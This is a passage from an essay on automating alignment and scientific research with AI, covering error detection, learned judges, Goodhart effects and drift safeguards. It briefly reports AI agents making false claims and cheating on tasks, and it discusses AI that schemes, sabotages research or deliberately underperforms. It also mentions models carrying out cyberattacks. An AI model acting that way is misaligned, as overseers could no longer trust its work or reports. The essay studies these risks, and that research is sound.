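Human researchers make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why they may be harder to catch in automated work. Training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents built from the same model share blind spots, and they may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce more work than people can review, and their arguments may become too difficult for people to follow. The examples Bowkis and colleagues give from current models are mostly false claims and cheating on tasks, which are errors in results, so the case that automation worsens errors in judging significance is still mainly theoretical.

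In most fields, later research gradually exposes such mistakes. Physicists once thought that a substance called the ether carried light, and an experiment eventually contradicted this. But a company may release a model before anyone corrects an overoptimistic estimate of its safety.

### Where automated alignment research can fail

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists these difficulties among others in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). His goal is an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Even with such a system, people might not have enough time, computing power or staff to finish the work, or research at that level might not be enough to solve the alignment problem.

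People might also fail to get such a system. The AI may lack the ability, or it may be scheming and sabotage its research or deliberately hold back. A capable AI that isn't scheming could still disappoint if there are too few examples of good alignment research to train it on, if nobody has adapted it to the task, or if people cannot evaluate what it produces.

Carlsmith thinks this last problem depends on the type of research. Work that aims to raise a number is the easiest to evaluate. Experimental research takes more judgement, but people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Conceptual research is the hardest, because often people can check it only by thinking about it, and alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is good. People can also judge the process that produced the work, such as whether a colleague was honestly trying to get the right answer,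 but this evidence may be harder to obtain for an AI system.

### How far measurable problems can go

Carlsmith is still optimistic that automation can help with the harder work, because agents could run a huge number of experiments on oversight methods, how training generalises and how to detect scheming. People could then use the best tools to evaluate conceptual research. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for a similar reason. If the agents found a method that worked in many fields, researchers could use it to train agents on tasks without a clear score.

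People can also continue to choose the questions. Wen and colleagues point out that working on well-specified problems takes researchers' time away from vaguer ones that need human judgement. If agents take on the well-specified problems, the models' poor results on TASTE matter less, because the agents do not need to choose the research programme. People can use one good set of benchmarks to direct hundreds of experiments, so even a small amount of human judgement can guide a lot of research.

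This is a strong case for automating measurable safety work now. The ten-failures study already found useful training methods without agents that could set research priorities. But the argument for extending automation to conceptual research is incomplete, because if people cannot check an agent's answers to a difficult question, they need another reason to believe that training on easier questions has generalised to it. Bowkis and colleagues note that nobody can measure this generalisation directly without some way to evaluate the difficult task. They suggest testing agents on completed research that is too recent to be in their training data, and on tasks that are hard for a layperson to judge but easy for an expert.

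People who stay in charge of the questions also have more to interpret as agents produce more results. They must decide when a benchmark no longer reflects the risk it was meant to measure, and when to replace it. If agents begin to write the benchmarks, an error in one could affect every study that relies on it.

### The change of priorities in interpretability

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, recently had to choose which research to prioritise. For years its main goal was to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that over the past year the team had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also began work on describing models'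 thinking at different levels of detail.

One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people may catch less misbehaviour by reading what models write. Another is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators need to find out what the models were thinking at the time.

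These reasons are persuasive, but the team could not have made the decision with a benchmark alone. A benchmark could show which of two tools catches more misbehaviour in today's models. To compare such a tool with a complete theory of neural networks, the team also had to judge how long the theory would take, how soon dangerous models might arrive, and whether monitoring would still work on them. Short-term work would almost automatically score higher on a benchmark of present-day usefulness, because an unfinished theory has few practical uses yet.

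Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems where it could measure progress. The two teams' agreement is some evidence for the new direction, but weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be, because the teams work on similar models and read the same research.

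In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful about understanding the networks themselves. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He reports that ordinary design improvements raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer from almost none in an early image model to between 99% and 100%, without a larger model or different training data. If he is right, a fuller understanding may be closer than many researchers feared, which would strengthen the case for long-term work. The teams would still have to decide whether it could arrive soon enough to justify moving people away from monitoring.

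## How a learned judge can drift from human priorities

The interpretability teams relied on human judgement to set their new priorities. A laboratory with thousands of proposals may instead let a learned judge do most of the choosing. Even if the judge matches people's preferences well in tests, picking only the ideas it scores highest favours those it overrates. If the judge is also trained on its own choices, its errors can grow.

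### Value and bias in the top-scored idea

Suppose a judge's score S for an idea is the sum of the idea's true value V and a bias B, which is whatever else raises the score, such as a fashionable topic or confident wording. Suppose also that V and B are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring idea out of 1,000 scores on average 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.

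The expected value of an idea with score s is

s × variance of V/(variance of V + variance of B) = s/2.

On average, the winner's score consists of 2.3 units of value and 2.3 units of bias. A perfect judge would have picked an idea worth 3.2, and a random pick would average 0. The judge is therefore useful, but a laboratory that takes the scores literally will expect twice as much value as it gets.

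Adding candidates still helps in this model, because value stays at half of the score and the score keeps growing. The result changes if the bias has heavier tails, meaning that extreme values are more common. For example, a judge might be slightly wrong about most ideas but very wrong about a few, such as those that resemble highly cited abstracts. The table compares normal bias with a heavy-tailed bias of the same standard deviation (a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom).

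| Candidates | Winner's score, normal bias | Winner's value, normal bias | Winner's score, heavy-tailed bias | Winner's value, heavy-tailed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 17.5 | 0.3 |

When the judge's bias is heavy-tailed, the top-scoring idea out of 10,000 is worth less than the top-scoring idea out of 10, although its score is eight times as high. This bias exceeds 5 about once in 600 ideas, whereas a normally distributed bias does so about once in 3.5 million. An idea that scores 10 is therefore almost certainly an ordinary idea with a very large bias, and a large enough pool will nearly always contain such an idea.

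*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the error is heavy-tailed enough and value has lighter tails, the expected value of ideas scoring above a cut-off falls back to the average as the cut-off rises. If the error is light-tailed and value has no upper limit, their expected value grows without bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that a power-law error can make score and value negatively correlated among the top-scored ideas.

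These results depend on whether research value or the judge's error has the heavier tail. Research value may be heavy-tailed, which would make strict selection work better than in the normal model. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models for chatbot answers were consistent with light tails. That is encouraging, but those models do not score research.

The theorems also assume that bias is independent of value, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which the least valuable items tend to have the largest errors, so maximising the score minimises the value. Something similar could happen if weak proposals contain the most exaggerated claims.

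A judge's scores can correlate well with reference labels overall even if it is poor at choosing among answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference labels across 5,000 prompts. When picking the best of four answers to a prompt, the judge achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random pick. Much of the 0.47 came from differences between prompts, and the correlation within a prompt was only 0.27. The normal model predicts that a judge's share of the possible improvement equals its within-prompt correlation, which here would be 27%, close to the observed 21%. The judge also gave tied scores in 67% of comparisons. A laboratory choosing among proposals for one problem should therefore test its judge on sets of proposals that address the same problem.

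### Training a generator on the score

A judge's biases spread when a laboratory trains a generator on its scores. Suppose the laboratory keeps the top-scored 10% of ideas in each round and trains the generator to write more like them. In the normal model, these ideas are 1.24 units above average in both value and bias. Confident wording is probably easier to imitate than good judgement, so suppose the next generation keeps 80% of the gain in bias and only 20% of the gain in value. If the spread of ideas stays the same, after five rounds the average idea has gained 5.0 units of bias and 1.2 of value. Value then accounts for a fifth of the improvement in scores, compared with half under selection alone. The percentages are invented, but bias will make up more of the improvement than it does under selection alone whenever it is easier to imitate than value.

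The generator can also move towards kinds of ideas absent from the judge's training data, where the judge's errors may be larger. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that judges' scores became inflated when models trained on them. The same inflation appeared without training when a judge selected the best of 16 answers to programming problems, which the researchers could check by running the code. Research proposals can't be checked this way, so people could mistake inflated scores for progress.

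### Predictions that help to make themselves true

A judge's choices affect what researchers work on, and its developers may later use the resulting papers to retrain it. This feedback can cause the judge to drift even if every record is accurate. Eurisko's rule H59, by contrast, got its inflated rating from inaccurate records, because it credited itself with other rules' discoveries.

Suppose that two topics are equally valuable, but 55% of researchers work on the first. They write 55% of the proposals. Their papers also collect more citations, because more people are there to cite them. If a proposal's chance of funding is proportional to its expected citations, and those are proportional to the topic's size x, the topic's share in the next round is

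x²/(x² + (1 − x)²).

The larger topic's share grows from 55% to 60%, 69%, 83% and then 96% over four rounds. A judge retrained each round would predict citations correctly throughout, so an accuracy test would not reveal the problem. The share grows only because popularity counts twice, raising both the number of proposals on a topic and each proposal's chance of being funded. If the laboratory funded both topics in proportion to their proposals, the shares would stay at 55% and 45%.

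Khosrowi, in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, applies the idea of performativity to systems that predict discoveries or recommend research. A performative prediction affects the thing it predicts, as when a forecast that a bank will run short of money leads customers to withdraw theirs. Predictions about research can also undermine themselves, because scientists may avoid a promising topic if they expect too much competition. Khosrowi distinguishes five possible effects of such systems:

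- They speed up worthwhile or worthless work that people would have done anyway.
- They lead people to worthwhile work that they would have missed.
- They direct effort to work that isn't worth doing.
- They prevent worthwhile work that people would otherwise have done.
- They prevent work that was not worth doing.

If a system's predictions are correct before anyone uses it, it has learned something about how research develops. Once researchers follow its advice, its accuracy also reflects its influence over them, and it could become highly accurate by persuading them to pursue whatever it names. Separating what it has learned from its influence requires knowing what would have happened without it, for example by withholding its recommendations from a random group of researchers.

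Khosrowi also warns against concluding that researchers should do something because they probably will. Researchers may be likely to connect two ideas only because rich, well-connected institutions work on both. Human funders make the same mistake, as Khosrowi acknowledges, but a widely used system would repeat it in the same way across many laboratories. This is mostly a warning about the future, since it is unclear how widely scientists will adopt such systems.

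### Whether AI use is narrowing science

The strongest evidence of narrowing comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences and identified 310,957 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. But samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less ground than equal-sized samples of non-AI papers, measured by how far apart the papers were in meaning. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

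Data availability seemed to explain much of the concentration, while a topic's popularity and funding priority were almost unrelated to it. AI tools may therefore draw scientists towards questions with plenty of data and away from those with little, such as the origins of natural phenomena. Individual rewards make this worse, because a scientist can benefit from joining a crowded topic even if science would benefit more from work on a neglected one.

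Hao and colleagues say that they could not fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data also predate language models. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they could be tightly clustered without reducing the variety of science overall.

Studies of the whole literature since 2022 have found less narrowing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. Topic diversity was flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began years before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. In the health and life sciences, diversity appeared to drop sharply after 2022, but much of the drop came from standard passages about licences, data and authors' roles. Removing 105 of these stock phrases brought the trend much closer to the flat ones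 in physics and mathematics.

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, found signs that research had broadened. Among 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine, 35.5% published in a field new to them in 2025, up from 30.4% in 2022. Papers also became more evenly spread across topics, which suggests that scientists were not all moving into the same few areas. Scientists whose writing showed the most signs of AI assistance already worked more broadly than others before 2022, and the gap then grew. The study is descriptive, so AI may not have caused the change.

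The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to reach the top tenth on measures combining novelty and citations. Applying existing AI tools was associated mainly with new combinations of known ideas, while adapting AI to a field's own problems was associated mainly with new concepts. Ding and colleagues also cite evidence that AI-assisted proposals to the US National Institutes of Health were more likely to win funding but less distinctive. This evidence is more relevant to the feedback loop, because funding decisions determine which work happens next.

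The effect of AI probably also depends on which part of research it makes easier. In the mathematical model in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026), researchers become more selective about what they publish when language models mainly help them find promising projects, and less selective when language models mainly help them publish existing data.

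There is good evidence that AI papers cluster, but not that language models have narrowed science as a whole. None of these studies isolates the effect of a learned judge, and publications lag behind the choice of projects. A judge could still cause narrowing if many funders adopted it.

### Whose priorities should count

To say that a judge has drifted, people need some idea of what it should have favoured. Philosophers and scientists have long disagreed about who should decide this.

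In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued for letting independent scientists choose their own problems. He compared them to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. They make faster progress if each watches the others and looks for the next piece to add than if a central authority assigns the pieces. No scientist understands all of science, but each can judge neighbouring work, and these overlapping judgements create common standards. The main objection is that the public pays for much of this research and may need something that scientists find dull. A community of excellent researchers could neglect a disease that mostly affects poor people, and adjusting to one another's work would not correct this.

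The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought researchers should not be the only judges of their own field's importance. In *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963), he accepted two internal criteria, whether a field is ready for progress and whether its researchers are competent. But he gave more weight to external criteria: usefulness for technology, social benefit, and how much the field helps neighbouring sciences. By these standards he rated molecular biology highly and high-energy physics much lower. The main objection is that outsiders can't reliably foresee such benefits. The World Wide Web, for example, began as a tool for sharing information at CERN, a high-energy physics laboratory. The external criteria also have no common scale, so somebody has to decide how much social benefit is worth a given loss to neighbouring sciences.

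Philip Kitcher's ideal of well-ordered science gives the public a larger role. He imagines representatives of different groups choosing a research agenda after they learn what science could offer and understand one another's needs. Their preferences change as they learn, so this is not a simple vote. The main objection is that this discussion never takes place. Somebody has to guess its outcome, and experts who do so may substitute their own priorities.

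Choosing the training labels for a learned judge means choosing whose priorities count. A judge trained on citations comes closest to Polanyi's view, since researchers decide what to cite. But his argument depends on many people choosing independently, and a single judge that ranked everyone's proposals would be much like the central authority he opposed. Weinberg's criteria suggest counting use by other fields separately from use within a paper's own field. Kitcher's ideal would require labels from people such as patients, after they had learned enough to give an informed opinion.

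Khosrowi objects to settling the goals first and letting a system find the best way to reach them, because goals often change during research. For example, work on machine learning revealed fairness problems that then became research topics. Researchers competing for publications and funding may also accept a system's suggestions without considering whether the goals still make sense. These objections are good reasons to review the goals regularly, but they do not rule out automated judges.

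### Evidence for the main safeguards

Fresh human labels can reveal when a judge no longer matches what people want. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 65%, a laboratory needs about 1,400 labelled pairs from before the fall and 1,400 from after it. TASTE's researchers spent ten minutes on each proposal, and many of their labels were still unreliable. At that pace, one person would need about 460 hours to label each set. The pairs should also include proposals the judge rejected, because people who see only its selections cannot notice what it misses, and their own preferences may gradually adapt to those selections.

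Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. In the normal model with 1,000 ideas, averaging four judges with independent biases raises the winner's value from 2.3 to 2.9. If their biases correlate at 0.6, the value rises only to 2.5, and even unlimited judges of the same kind would raise it only to 2.6. Shared bias is a real concern because several families of judge models gave inflated scores in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. The direction of the bias depended on whether the instructions were strict or lenient, not on whether the answers were right. When judges wrote their own solutions first, those that could solve the task improved, but the weakest got worse. Varying the instructions and sources of evidence may therefore help more than adding another model trained on similar data.

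Rewards tied to execution worked well in the experiments on measurable alignment failures, but they depend on a good benchmark. They can also narrow the search. Si and colleagues' model, for example, learned to repeat two simple ideas that reliably ran.

A laboratory can also reserve some effort for ideas the judge rejects. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. For example, Artiles and colleagues found that ideas far from researchers' habits could score as well as ordinary ones. A small reserve would rarely rescue a great idea. If 2% of the rejected proposals are worthwhile and the laboratory funds ten at random, it has an 18% chance of including at least one. If it funds 100, the chance is 87%. The reserve is more useful for measurement, because without it the laboratory has no results from rejected proposals and cannot estimate what it loses by following the judge.

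### Models of one researcher's taste

When two people want different things, a single judge must be wrong for at least one of them. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to model researchers separately in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*. Their system scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. It then predicts which of two proposals a person will choose, using a weighted sum of the score differences plus rules for particular circumstances. The weights start from a general judge and change as the person compares proposals.

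Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs for training and 10 for testing. A prediction counted only if it was right in both orders, and the researchers' more confident choices counted more. The final models scored 0.693, and the general judge alone scored 0.680. With 70 test pairs, this difference is about one comparison, so the average benefit was negligible. Adding labels did not steadily raise the score either. In a run with a smaller language model, the score rose from 0.538 with no personal labels to 0.648 with 13, then fell to 0.613 with 15.

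Researchers disagreed in ways the averages don't show. Two researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, and the personal models predicted more of these choices than a version that only changed the weights. Fan and colleagues also tried the system with 20 researchers in four fields. When its suggestion differed from that of a language model that only read the person's earlier choices, users engaged more with the personal system's suggestion in 68% of untied pairs. Engagement ranged from inspecting a proposal to adopting it, so this doesn't show that the chosen research was better.

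Many personal models could preserve more variety than one shared judge, but each can also reinforce its user's blind spots. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system that changes its user's preferences, and found that optimising the system's measure of success could end up harming its real goal. A researcher who sees only proposals that fit past choices may have a similar problem.

### A research loop designed not to drift

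Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, tested a personal model of taste inside an automated research loop. The agents tried to train a simulated four-legged robot to cross rooms more crowded than those in its training. An earlier version of the loop had kept making small refinements to its best design instead of testing new explanations. The new version had three safeguards:

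- Before each experiment, an agent wrote down a prediction and the result that would count against it. Nobody could change these afterwards.
- Most agents could only do mechanical work, such as writing code or checking it against the rules.
- A program called kkanbu, which stored one researcher's values and ways of reasoning, advised on what to study next.

The team ran the loop with and without kkanbu, in 11 lines of research each time. The agents did not revert to polishing their best design in either version. They rejected 20 of the 27 hypotheses they finished testing with kkanbu, and 19 of 27 without it. Once, without kkanbu, they recorded a 2.6-point improvement as a failure because they had predicted at least 3 points.

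The version without kkanbu produced the best trained robot, which scored 91.0 out of 100. Two failed experiments had shown the agents that their training examples never included the robot stepping sideways, so they made new examples. With kkanbu, the best trained robot scored 88.5. But only the agents in that version tried adjusting a robot after training, and a filter that slowed the robot near obstacles raised one robot's score from 87.5 to 92.4. The team had picked the filter's setting using the same tests that produced the final score, so 92.4 is probably a little too high.

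kkanbu mainly changed where the agents looked and what they remembered. It carried a failure from one line of research to another within a day, whereas without it seven lines separately reached the same diagnosis of the training examples. Its hypotheses were no more often correct, and its own bets led to the most expensive failures. A different researcher ran each version, so some of these differences may come from the people involved.

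Zhang and colleagues conclude that the written predictions and fixed roles were enough to prevent drift. They did not run a matched version without those safeguards, so their conclusion rests on a comparison with the earlier loop. The shared instructions already contained much of the researcher's taste, which makes it hard to measure what kkanbu added. Because kkanbu's profile stayed fixed during the run, the experiment could not show whether a judge would still follow a researcher's priorities if it kept learning from the work it had chosen.
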